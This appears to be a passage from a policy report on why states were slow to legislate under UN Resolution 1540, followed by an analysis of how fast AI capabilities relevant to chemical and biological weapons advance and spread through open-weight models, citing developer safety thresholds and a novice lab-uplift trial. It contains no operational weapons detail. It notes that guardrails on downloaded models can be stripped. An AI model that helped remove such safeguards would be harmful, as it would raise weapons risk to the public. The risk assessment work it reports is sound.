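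Security Council Report found in March 2026 that only six of the Committee's nine expert posts were filled and that Council members had not yet agreed on a chair for the year. Members disagree about how closely the Committee should supervise the experts. Russia favours strict direction, while the United States wants less oversight. At present, the experts' proposals go ahead only if no Committee member objects.

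The Committee was due to complete its last review in 2021, but the pandemic forced most meetings online. The Council extended the mandate to February 2022 and then to November 2022 so that the Committee could finish (United Nations, 2022). For the 2016 review, the experts started updating the matrices in 2014, and the Committee submitted its report in December 2016, at least two years later. A similar pace this time would put the results in 2028.

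## Why national laws came late: individual states and causes

The histories of individual states help explain why laws came late, because they show how long each stage took and who was pressing for the law at the time. Worldwide totals cannot explain the delay. The six states below all came under the duty on 28 April 2004. They are not a representative sample, because five are in Asia and several attracted unusual attention from the United States.

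| State | Main statute | Time from the vote | Export licensing | Time from the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 23 September 2004 | 5 months | Full rules in 2009 | About 5 years |
| India | 6 June 2005 | 13 months | Since 1995 | Already in place |
| Malaysia | 10 June 2010 | 6 years | Planned for 1 October 2010 | 6 years 5 months, if on time |
| Philippines | 13 November 2015 | 11 years 6 months | October 2020 | 16 years 5 months |
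| Thailand | 30 April 2019 | 15 years | 30 July 2026, nuclear items only | 22 years 3 months |
| The Gambia | Still identifying gaps in July 2026 | More than 22 years | – | – |

The statute dates are the date of presidential assent for Pakistan and India, the date of official publication for Malaysia and Thailand, and the date on the Act itself for the Philippines.

### Pakistan and India

Pakistan argued in 2004 that the Security Council could not legislate for the world, but it passed an export control law within five months. Kohlmeier's *Pakistan Introduces Export Control Bill* reports that the cabinet approved the bill on 5 May 2004, a week after the vote on Resolution 1540, so drafting had probably begun before the vote. NTI's *A.Q. Khan Revelations* traces the new rules to the aftermath of Khan's exposure, when the foreign ministry set out to meet the concerns of the United States and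 the International Atomic Energy Agency. But the resolution probably helped. As a Council member, Pakistan had officially seen the draft resolution in March, and Frontline's *For a controls regime* (2005) quotes a passage in which the bill is presented as a way to fulfil the duty under Resolution 1540.

Pakistan's president signed the act on 23 September 2004 and it took effect the same day, according to SECDIV, the export control division of the country's foreign ministry. It covers the export, transit and trans-shipment of nuclear and biological items, and violators face up to 14 years in prison. The Arms Control Association reported that the act did not apply retroactively, so prosecutors could not use it against Khan.

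Working controls took much longer. The government issued control lists in October 2005, set up SECDIV as the licensing authority in 2007 and published the licensing and enforcement rules only in 2009. The drafters left chemical weapons out of the act because Pakistan already had regulations under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but Frontline points out that those regulations covered trade in chemicals and not the bombs or spray tanks that could deliver them.

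Pakistan was slower to pass a law on biological weapons. According to the *Note verbale dated 3 June 2008 from the Permanent Mission of Pakistan* (2010), officials began work on a separate statute in early 2006, but parliament had still not enacted it more than two years later. The government believed that existing laws already met its treaty obligations, which may have made the bill less urgent. Foreign pressure was also mostly about Khan's sales of nuclear technology.

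India, too, had objected to the resolution and then legislated quickly. It had licensed dual-use exports since 1995 and had revised its control list in 2000. Frontline reported that the United States considered this system ineffective and had made better controls a condition for selling India more advanced technology. American officials were discussing this with India before the Council voted. The resolution added urgency and made part of this bilateral bargain an obligation.

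India's parliament passed the nonproliferation bill on 13 May 2005 and the president signed it on 6 June, according to *UNSCR 1540* from IDSA, a defence research institute in Delhi. The law added controls on transit, trans-shipment and brokering. The Arms Control Association's *India Passes Nonproliferation Legislation* gives two motives: India's duty under Resolution 1540 and its hope of obtaining civilian nuclear technology. A later Frontline article notes that the United States had made controls on non-State actors a condition for the next phase of its technology agreement with India.

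Indian officials said several times that the 2005 act fulfilled the country's duties under the resolution, but it lacked the specific ban on financing that paragraph 2 requires. The government relied on orders under a 1947 law for financial measures until it amended the 2005 act in 2022. The minister who presented the amendment said that the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) needed "very specific reference to financing" (Rediff, 2022). India passed its general law 13 months after the resolution but took about 18 years to add an explicit ban on financing.

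India reported the amendment to the 1540 Committee in its *Note verbale dated 4 August 2023 from the Permanent Mission of India* (2023). The note also states that the Committee's review had found India's measures consistent with the matrix. This is a limited endorsement, because the Committee says the matrix does not measure compliance.

### Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand

Malaysia's law took six years, even though the Khan network had used a factory there. MITI's *Strategic Trade Act 2010* (2010), a summary by the trade ministry, shows that most of that time passed before the bill reached parliament. The cabinet agreed on 5 October 2005, 17 months after the vote, that the country needed a comprehensive law. It approved the finished bill almost four and a half years later, on 26 March 2010. The two houses of parliament and the king then took only about ten weeks to approve it. Some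 accounts date the law to April 2010, but only the lower house had passed it by then.

*Malaysia's Export Control Law* (Lieggi and Sabatini) attributes the delay largely to fears that controls would harm trade. South-East Asian governments also complained that Resolution 1540 was an "unfunded mandate". In its first report to the 1540 Committee, in 2004, Malaysia described a disjointed system based mainly on economic considerations but said it needed no assistance.

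Smugglers took advantage of the delay. Lieggi and Sabatini write that Malaysian ports became noticeably more popular with smugglers after Dubai tightened its controls on trans-shipment. From August 2008, the United States charged, convicted or sentenced defendants in at least six cases of American military technology passing through Malaysia. The resolution's supporters had described this weak-link problem in 2004. Malaysia had been under a legal duty the whole time, but this made little practical difference to the traffickers.

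American officials helped to draft the new law, and in February 2009 the US ambassador publicly urged Malaysia to move faster. A new prime minister, Najib Razak, took office that year and wanted better relations with Washington. The lower house passed the bill days before he attended President Obama's Nuclear Security Summit in April 2010. This spared Malaysia embarrassment at the summit, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Malaysia Finally Adopts National Export Controls*. The government denied any connection (Arms Control Wonk, 2010). It is hard to believe that the summit did not affect the date of the vote, but drafting had begun years before anyone planned the summit.

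The argument that governments are slow to carry out texts they did not want fits the Philippines poorly, because the country co-sponsored Resolution 1540. Its law still took almost twice as long as Malaysia's. The policy section of the Philippines' *Strategic Trade Management Act* (2015) refers to the country's international commitments, but it is not clear why Congress acted in November 2015.

The Philippine act required implementing rules within six months, according to Digest.ph's *An Act Preventing the Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. A WTO database gives their publication date as 25 September 2018, more than two years late. Janice Sacedon-Dimayacyac, who directs the country's strategic trade office, said in an interview in *Domestic Controls* (2024), an issue of the UN-published journal *1540 Compass*, that drafting took two years, partly because officials studied the licensing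 systems of seven other jurisdictions. Approval and publication took another year. Controls began in 2019, and the office issued its first permits in October 2020.

She credits the new system with raising exports of strategic goods from $3.6 million in the last three months of 2020 to $14.4 billion in 2023. Real trade can hardly have grown that much. More likely, exporters only gradually began to apply for permits. If so, the figures suggest that the controls took another year or two to reach most of the trade, since the total was already $13.9 billion in 2022.

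Thailand first tried the simpler method of regulating dual-use goods under an existing trade law, and its commerce ministry issued a notification in October 2015. The ministry then stopped revising the notification and worked on a new act instead (Baker McKenzie, *New Trade Control on Weapons of Mass Destruction Related Items Act*, 2019). The government published the act on 30 April 2019, and its main provisions took effect on 1 January 2020. Since 2021, exporters have faced extra rules where there is reasonable doubt about an item's end use or end user (Mentes, *Thailand's Strategic Trade Control Regulatory Updates*, 2025).

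Thailand's licensing of dual-use exports missed two target dates. In July 2024 the commerce ministry expected to start by mid-2025 (The Star, *Thailand to introduce licensing measures for dual use items*, 2024). In November 2025 a committee involving 13 state agencies approved a start in early 2026 (The Nation, *Commerce ministry launches 'licensing' scheme to control dual-use exports*, 2025). The control list appeared in the official gazette on 21 May 2026 (Thairath, 2026). KPMG's *Thailand introduces licensing for export and re-export of dual-use items (DUIs)* (2026) gives 30 July 2026 as the date from which exporters need a licence.

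Thailand's licence requirement covers only nuclear materials, facilities and equipment, the first of ten categories. Navigation, marine and aerospace items are due to follow over the next few years, and the other categories after that. The EU's control list has the same ten categories and puts equipment for growing bacteria under materials processing. If Thailand's list does the same, the trader in Orvania's port could ship this equipment from Thailand for years without an ordinary licence, unless someone had reason to suspect the buyer.

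Resolution 1540 supplied the legal reason for Thailand's controls, but there was also American pressure, and much of the political argument was about trade. The US ambassador and a State Department official raised licensing with the commerce minister in July 2024. The minister cited the resolution in reply, but The Star's article added that if Washington wanted stricter controls, it should treat Thai solar panels fairly. By November 2025 a new minister was presenting licensing as a way to reassure investors.

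UNODA counted six of ASEAN's eleven members as having export control laws by March 2026. Thailand is presumably one of them, although it did not yet license anything under its law.

### The Gambia

The Gambia asked the 1540 Committee for assistance in May 2026. On 21 July its defence ministry and UNODA opened a two-day workshop to examine existing laws and institutions for gaps, according to The Point's *Gambia strengthens national security framework through UN Resolution 1540 implementations* (2026). A state would normally do this work before drafting a bill.

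In a speech an official read for him, the defence minister said the country neither possesses nor produces weapons of mass destruction. He argued it needed controls anyway because of its seaports, airport, land borders and position on the West African coast. The Point describes no scandal, trade dispute or summit that might have prompted the government to act sooner.

At the workshop, the EU's ambassador said that the EU had given more than €6 million since 2006 to global and regional disarmament and non-proliferation work, including legal reform, border management and export controls. That is about €300,000 a year over twenty years. The EU also funds export control work through other programmes, but a state that is a low priority under them has few other sources of help.

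### Weighing the causes

In these cases, pressure from outside the 1540 system best predicts how quickly states acted. This is clearest within a single country, because wealth, legal tradition and attitude to the Council stay roughly the same. Resolution 1540 imposed all of the following duties on the same day, yet Pakistan passed its nuclear export law in five months and still had not finished its biological weapons bill after two years. India moved quickly on the controls that the United States wanted and added the ban on financing when FATF required it.

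Pressure doesn't explain everything, because the Khan affair also embarrassed Malaysia, which still took six years to pass a law. Pakistan had more at stake, because its own leading nuclear scientist had run the network and it depended on American support. Pakistan also had less high-technology trade to lose than Malaysia.

Most of the delay in the six states came before a bill reached parliament or after it left, which weakens crowded legislatures as an explanation. Pakistan's parliament took just over three months from the bill's introduction to the final vote, and Malaysia's bill moved from one house to the other in a month. The exception is Thailand, where the government submitted a draft in September 2016 and published the act more than two and a half years later, though legal review by the state's advisers took up part of that time. A busy parliament may still discourage a cabinet from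 preparing a bill, which these dates would not show.

A shortage of specialists also explains part of the delay, especially after the statute is passed. Export controls need people who can tell an ordinary pump from one suitable for a weapons plant. The Philippines set up a special committee so that technical agencies could help its trade office classify goods, and three other committees for customs, intelligence and enforcement. The policy body above them has 14 cabinet members. India's licensing group brings together 13 ministries and organisations every month. A small state has to cover the same range of subjects with far fewer officials, and those who understand the resolution usually have other duties too.

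Low perceived risk probably matters most in countries like The Gambia. A health ministry with a limited budget can reasonably rank malaria above a hypothetical shipment of centrifuge parts. The Malaysian case shows that this judgement can be mistaken, because traffickers choose ports for their weak controls, whatever the country produces. Even a government that understands the risk has little domestic reason to hurry, because the harm would mostly fall on other countries.

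Resolution 1540 does not define the "appropriate effective" laws it requires, and the effect of this has been mixed. Philippine officials spent two years drafting their law, part of it comparing foreign systems, and a recognised model might have saved some of that time. Pakistan faced the same vague wording but had lists ready 13 months after its act, because it combined the lists of existing supplier groups and adopted the EU's numbering. Vague wording causes the most difficulty where a government has no experienced adviser to tell it which model to copy. It also allows a government to decide more easily that it has already done enough.

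Existing terrorism laws can encourage that decision. They often require proof of terrorist intent, which the resolution does not. The trader in Orvania's port wants money and may not care what the buyer plans to do, so a terrorism charge against him could fail. A justice ministry that reports its terrorism act and considers the matter closed will not draft the missing offence, and the gap can go unnoticed for decades. This probably affects how complete laws are more than how quickly states pass them.

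Finally, Resolution 1540 attaches no penalty to delay. A deadline alone would not have solved this. The Philippines missed the deadline in its own statute by more than two years, and many parties to the chemical convention missed theirs. The deadlines that worked carried consequences, such as losing access to technology or facing an uncomfortable meeting in Washington. Individual governments and FATF impose these consequences selectively, and they have little reason to spend the same effort on a small country that sells nothing sensitive.

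### How the 1540 Committee helps

The Committee cannot impose consequences, so it relies on assistance. It works mainly through contact persons, action plans, donor matching and visits, and each of these depends on the state taking an interest.

Most states have named an official as the contact person for the Committee and its experts. Gahlaut (2022), in *1540 Points of Contact (POCs)*, explains that neither the Council nor the Committee has defined the job. In some countries the contact forwards letters between the UN and the ministries, while in others the contact coordinates all the work. In her survey for the Stimson Center, 52% of respondents had received no briefing on the resolution when they started, and most of those never received one. About 55% of respondents spent less than a tenth of their working time on the resolution.

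None of the 34 replies came from South or East Asia, so the survey has no data on the five Asian states above. Those who replied were probably also more engaged than those who did not, so the typical contact person may have even less time and training than the respondents.

A voluntary action plan sets out what a state intends to do and in what order. Costa Rica is preparing one. The Organization of American States led a first workshop in August 2025, and a second, funded by Germany, followed in April 2026 with more than 40 participants from nearly 20 ministries and institutions. Such a plan can identify which ministry should draft which law, but parliament still has to pass it. The number of plans is uncertain. The Committee's briefing in August 2025 gave 39 states, while the United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee* (2025), a summary of the same meeting,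 gives 48. The higher figure may count plans, since a state can submit more than one.

A state must fill in a request form before it can be matched with a donor. The United Nations summary mentions 33 requests from 24 states. At an open meeting in October 2024, Sierra Leone advised other states to make their requests detailed and specific, but a state that lacks specialists may not know enough to do so. Donors also have to agree, and UNODA describes funding as increasingly constrained and competitive.

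Much of the practical help goes through programmes outside the Committee's system. The US State Department helped Malaysia write its rules and set up licensing. The EU's export control programme has worked with 53 countries. By late 2024, the US and EU programmes had held seven workshops on drafting Vietnam's law and had helped Moldova pass one. Donors choose these partners partly for their own reasons, such as trade links or known smuggling routes. The Committee's system should be most useful to the states that donors overlook, but these states are also the least likely to submit a good request.

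The experts can visit a country or attend a workshop only by invitation. States can also invite their neighbours to review their controls. Singapore and the Philippines held the first such review to focus on export controls, and several Latin American governments have found similar exercises useful.

### Deadlock in the Committee

Even when a state invites an expert, the Committee's no-objection rule lets any one of its members keep that expert at home.

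At the Council's August 2025 meeting, the United States accused Russia of using this rule to keep experts away from events, particularly those with Western sponsors or on sensitive subjects such as synthetic pathogens. It said Russia had recently stopped an expert from attending a forum on national implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention. Britain complained of "unwarranted objections" without naming anyone (Quinn, 2025, *The United Kingdom reiterates its call for all States to fully implement their obligations*). The United States wants the Committee to supervise the experts less closely.

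Russia replied to such criticism by appealing to the Committee's mandate. It argued that the resolution places serious obligations on national authorities and that nobody should use these as a pretext for interfering in a state's internal affairs. In its view, the Committee has no control or oversight role and should not take up subjects such as counter-terrorism, information security or sanctions. Russia also wants the experts to work under the Committee's strict direction.

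Russia is right that the Council gave the Committee no power to investigate states, and some governments might cooperate less if they saw the experts as inspectors. But these are poor reasons to stop an expert from speaking at a workshop whose hosts have asked for one. In October 2024 the United States suggested publishing criteria for deciding which events experts may attend. The American representative admitted that this would not end the disagreement, but governments planning workshops would at least know what kind of invitation is likely to fail.

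When the Council met in August 2025, the Committee had also failed to agree a programme of work for that year. The United States blamed China and accused it of spreading a false account of how export controls affect trade. China rejected the charge and told the Council that developing countries should not face restrictions on peaceful technology. Pakistan made a similar point, saying that supplier groups act as exclusive clubs. These governments have a real interest in the matter, since export controls can also keep useful equipment from poor countries. The Committee did adopt a programme for the year from February 2026, when no member objected.

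Staffing is a separate problem, though the same rivalries may make it worse. The Group of Experts was two members short in December 2024 and had lost another by March 2026. Experts serve for five years at most, so posts fall vacant regularly. Each permanent Council member normally nominates one expert, and the rest come from a list of candidates proposed by other states. In December 2024 the two experts from outside the permanent five came from Brazil and Germany, and no expert came from Africa, the region with the fewest recorded measures.

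The Committee still had no chair that March, so the United States, as the Council's president for the month, gave the annual briefing instead.

Most of the delay in the six states came before the deadlock of 2025 and so had other causes. Malaysia took until 2010 and the Philippines until 2015. The deadlock will mainly hurt states that are starting now. The Gambia, for example, has asked for help while the Committee has fewer experts than it should and has to update matrices for 193 countries before the 2027 review.

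### Delays that any duty would bring, and delays specific to Resolution 1540

States carrying out any international duty to legislate have to deal with ministries that disagree, busy drafters and industries that fear the cost. Many parties to the chemical convention were late too. These obstacles seem to explain most of the time between statute and enforcement in the six states. Pakistan needed about five years after its act to complete its rules, the Philippines almost five to issue a permit, and Thailand more than seven to require a licence for a single category. Each government had already accepted the duty and chosen its own law, but still had to write lists, hire staff and persuade exporters.

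The breadth of Resolution 1540 adds to this ordinary work. A state has to cover three kinds of weapon, their means of delivery, laboratories, borders, finance and transport, and the resolution does not say where to begin. A narrower mandate would probably have produced complete laws sooner, but left open some of the gaps the Council wanted to close.

The resolution's design is more clearly responsible for the delay before a government starts work. Malaysia's cabinet took 17 months to agree that it needed a law. Thailand's ministry issued its first notification more than eleven years after the vote, and The Gambia was still looking for gaps after 22 years. During that time, governments faced no deadline or inspections, and experts could visit only if invited. When Malaysia reported in 2004 that it needed no help, the Committee had no way to insist that it did.

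The missing control list, the late technical guide and the rule that lets one Committee member stop an expert's trip are also part of the design. The Council could change all three without amending the duties. A fixed date for a first draft law, with a standard list and a visit to every state that missed the date, might have saved Malaysia and the Philippines several years. It would have been much less help to the Philippine officials who already had a statute, a legal deadline and seven foreign systems to copy from, and still took almost five years to issue a permit.

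## How fast weapons-relevant AI capabilities change and spread

Weapons-relevant AI capability is an AI system's ability to give real help in making or using a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. Two intervals matter for how fast it changes and spreads. One is the time between models that change a developer's own judgement of the risk. The other is the time before an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, matches an earlier leading model. Both are much shorter than the years states spent setting up export licensing. The evidence is mostly about biology.

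### When a new model changes the risk judgement

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reports its safety tests in a system card published with each major release. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 sets out the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, obtain and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing new weapons.

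CB-1 is closer to the concern behind Resolution 1540, because a terrorist group is more likely to include a science graduate than to have the well-resourced team assumed in CB-2. CB-2 may matter more for governments. In August 2026 Anthropic cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably run offensive biological and chemical programmes, which access to unrestricted models could speed up.

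Anthropic's assessments grew more serious with successive models. It released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give significant help, according to a summary of the model's *System card* (2025). *Section 2*, an online summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that by April 2026 Anthropic thought that model had probably crossed CB-1. In June Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It believed that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups.

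Anthropic's judgement did not change with the next four releases in the table. It put Claude Opus 5 at CB-1 but not CB-2 in July and reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 and no improvement on several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. In November, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

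| Date | Model | Anthropic's judgement | Change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out significant help | Yes |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | CB-1 probably crossed | Yes |
| 28 May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | No advance on its most capable model | No |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | CB-1, and a less clear "no" on CB-2 | Yes |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | CB-1, not CB-2 | No |
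| 1 September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | CB-1, not CB-2 | No |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | CB-1, not CB-2 | No |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Not CB-2 | No |

Anthropic released one of these models every 33 days on average between its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 and the release of Mythos 5.2. The company's judgement changed much less often. The first two changes in the table came about eleven months apart, the third followed about two months later, and there were none in the five months after that. A government that reacted to every release would mostly be reacting to small improvements, but one that reviewed the subject once a year could have missed two changes.

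These intervals come from a single company and partly reflect changes in its rules. In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a new version of its safety policy that puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds, and it later reworded CB-2. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the earlier text concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", whereas the current text requires a model to replace a world-leading specialist. The new wording looks harder to meet, although Anthropic calls it a clarification. Under the old wording, Anthropic's June finding about well-resourced groups might have been enough to cross the threshold.

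Even CB-1 is less definite than the table suggests. Anthropic writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, and that it has "conservatively treated" its recent models as if they did. This is a sensible way to choose safeguards, but it does not show that someone with a science degree could now make a weapon.

### How soon a downloadable model catches up

Anthropic can filter what users of its own service ask, and it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Mythos is a less restricted version of the same underlying model, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that organisations doing biomedical research can apply to use it. These controls depend on the company keeping the model on its own servers or those of its partners. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier,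 analysis finds* (2026) points out that users of an open-weight model can remove its guardrails. Nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its index, which combines many tests into a single score, the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 it had estimated a lag of three months and a gap of 7 points, so these two estimates give no sign that open models are catching up.

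Other estimates are mostly longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, its running list of findings, lists delays of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly and six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Semafor reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a delay of four to seven months in cyber capabilities. *How far behind is open-source AI?* checks the overall delay using a different index.

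| Published | Ability | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Overall (Epoch AI) | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Overall (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| June 2026 | Overall, one model (*How far behind is open-source AI?*) | 3.4 months |
| August 2026 | Cyber (UK AI Security Institute) | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

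None of these figures is for biology, where the delay could be longer or shorter. For example, a developer might lengthen it by leaving sensitive biological material out of an open model's training. The figures also measure how long ago closed models reached the level of current open models, which may differ from how long open models will take to catch up. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) reports that the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, and an open model could easily take more than 3.4 months to gain those nine points.

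With that warning, a delay of four to seven months after Mythos 5 would end between October 2026 and January 2027. Anthropic's judgement about significant help for well-resourced groups applied to that model without its safeguards, and an open-weight equivalent would reach the public more or less without safeguards. Running one may not require a data centre for long, because Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the leading models of a year or less before.

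The Security Council took 218 days to get from President Bush's request to the vote on Resolution 1540. Epoch AI's overall estimate is that open-weight models lag the leading model by about four months. At that rate, if talks of the same length began now, an open-weight model would match today's leading model about three months before the talks ended. On Epoch AI's cyber estimate, it would catch up at nearly the same time as the talks ended. Laws against making biological weapons took four to seven years to reach half of UN members, which is 12 to 21 times the four-month lag.

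### The trial with 153 novices

A more capable model matters for weapons only if people can do more with it. The best evidence on this is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports a randomised trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that laboratories use to carry genes.

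The organisers randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. They turned off the models' safety classifiers and gave participants a goal for each task but no instructions. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

On the study's main measure, four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, a difference that chance easily explains. More of the AI group succeeded at keeping cells alive (69% against 55%), but this could also be chance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, that gap was wider (80% against 63%) and statistically significant.

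The trial by Hong and colleagues is fairly good evidence against the models having a very large effect, but weak evidence against a modest one. The team had expected about 19% of participants to finish without AI and 40% with it, but so few finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

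Several findings suggest why the effect was small. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show careful handling. The models often gave wrong answers on the DNA task, and novices may not know enough to notice. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less, and the AI group's confidence in the models fell over the weeks.

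These results come from models that are now old. The trial began on 26 June 2025 with models including the Claude Opus 4 series, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and ended on 22 August, shortly after GPT-5 came out. Later models may be better at what these lacked. On Epoch AI's furniture test, which asks about photographs of furniture assembly in progress, the leading score rose from 28% to 80% in the ten months to September 2026. Furniture assembly and laboratory work both involve looking at an object and deciding what to do next, though they are different tasks.

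Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026, almost eight months after the trial began. By then, anyone could probably have downloaded a model with roughly the same overall ability as those tested, given a delay of three or four months before such models become available.

### What the expert-level tests measure

Models score very well on written biology tests. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a multiple-choice test with images, compared with an average of 22% for human experts. The model also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two longer virology tasks, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable.

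Such scores measure whether a model can answer an expert's question, not whether a novice would know to ask it or could carry out the answer by hand. Hong and colleagues chose models for their strong results on this virology test and similar ones, but the models produced no significant gain in the laboratory. Anthropic plans to retire an automated test on designing DNA fragments because it is increasingly unsure that a good score means the design would work.

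For this reason, Anthropic also asks people to work with the model and has experts rate the results. In the Mythos 5.1 exercises, specialists scored the model's help from 0 (no more useful than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). None gave it a 4. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning help that saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

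The specialists' comments help explain the CB-2 decision. Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas, made errors of scale and gave figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew enough to challenge these mistakes tended to catch them, while others carried them forward. Science fellows at Anthropic who tried a similar exercise produced plans that reviewers rated only marginally feasible. A model with this weakness helps trained people more than novices, so a trial with novices may understate the risk from a small group that includes a biologist.

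One exercise points the other way. Five teams, each with an AI specialist and a biologist with a doctorate, spent 16 hours planning how to protect a crop from an invented disease. The two teams with experts in plant disease scored slightly higher than the generalists, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Since CB-2 is about replacing scarce experts, this is probably the most worrying result Anthropic reports for the model. However, the teams produced only plans on paper, and no comparison group worked without AI.

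Anthropic ran further 16-hour exercises for Mythos 5.2, according to the model's system card, which Mowshowitz quotes. Graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible in the time without the model, and in another 14 of 16 did. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overrated how new its ideas were. The estimates of time saved are also opinions, since nobody timed a team working without the model.

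Scores on narrower tasks rose too. On a test of designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, a skill useful in medicine, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 79.1% for Mythos 5.1, 82.6% for Opus 5.5 and 85.1% for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic released all three within ten weeks and did not change its threshold judgement for any of them.

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has not explained what result would have crossed the threshold. He expects a sudden jump in some future model and is not convinced that the current method would detect it in advance. His first objection is hard to answer because outsiders cannot check Anthropic's judgement without a defined threshold. Outside reviewers at MCNAIR examined the Mythos 5.1 decision and noted that it depended on labour-intensive exercises. To their knowledge, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from the Opus 4.8 card of May 2026.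 These exercises are more realistic than multiple-choice questions, but they are difficult to repeat properly when new models arrive every few weeks.

### From a score to a usable weapon

Anthropic describes making these weapons as a long process with many bottlenecks and frequent failures. A better model mostly affects the knowledge required. Someone with a good plan still needs materials, equipment, a place to work and enough practice to notice when something has gone wrong. In the study by Hong and colleagues, only nine of the 153 novices completed the central tasks, although the organisers had supplied a fully equipped laboratory and materials. A terrorist group would have to acquire both without attracting attention. The study left that stage out, simplified some of the work and did not require participants to combine the tasks into a single project.

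These physical needs change much more slowly than the models. The group that bought equipment for growing bacteria from the trader in Orvania's port would need it as much in 2026 as in 2006. But the barrier these needs create can change. Hong and colleagues warn that their results are not a worst-case estimate, partly because developers may connect models to tools that automate laboratory work.

Trained people also start with some of what novices lack. On 10 September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models "could support biological weapons development". This suggests that studies of novices cover only part of the problem, although the wording does not establish that the scientists intended to build a weapon or that the models gave them important help. A trial of trained biologists using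 current models would be more useful to governments than another multiple-choice score. But if it took as long as the 2025 trial, its results would appear about eight months after it began, twice as long as open-weight models have recently taken to catch up.

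## Which duties could help before national AI laws exist

Open-weight models now catch up with the leading closed models within months, while most states took years to pass the laws that Resolution 1540 requires. A new Security Council mandate on AI would face the same delay, but only for duties that need new laws. Governments could comply with some duties as soon as the Council voted, and others would rely on criminal laws that most states already have. Rules for AI developers would need new laws in a few countries, while controls on downloads or laboratory supplies would need them almost everywhere.

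### What has to exist first

| Duty | What must exist before it works | When it could start to help |
|---|---|---|
| Self-restraint by states | The vote and a government order | Within days |
| Existing weapons bans, applied to people who use AI | A criminal law already in force | At once in most states, not at all in the rest |
| Safeguards by AI developers | Laws in the few states where developers work | Months to a few years |
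| Controls on downloads, hosting and laboratory supplies | Laws and trained officials almost everywhere | Many years |

A government can restrain itself before it has an AI law by instructing its own staff. For instance, if a defence laboratory keeps a model without safeguards for research, a minister can forbid staff to share it with outsiders. Paragraph 1 of Resolution 1540 bans "any form of support" to non-State actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, which probably already includes giving them a model for that purpose. A new Security Council resolution would mainly remove doubt on this point.

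States have more room for new self-restraint in how they handle their own weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council on 24 November 2026 that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A nuclear-armed government could adopt this rule by military order, without a statute, but other states could hardly check that it had done so. All five permanent members of the Council have nuclear weapons, so in a Council vote on this rule they would also be voting to restrict themselves.

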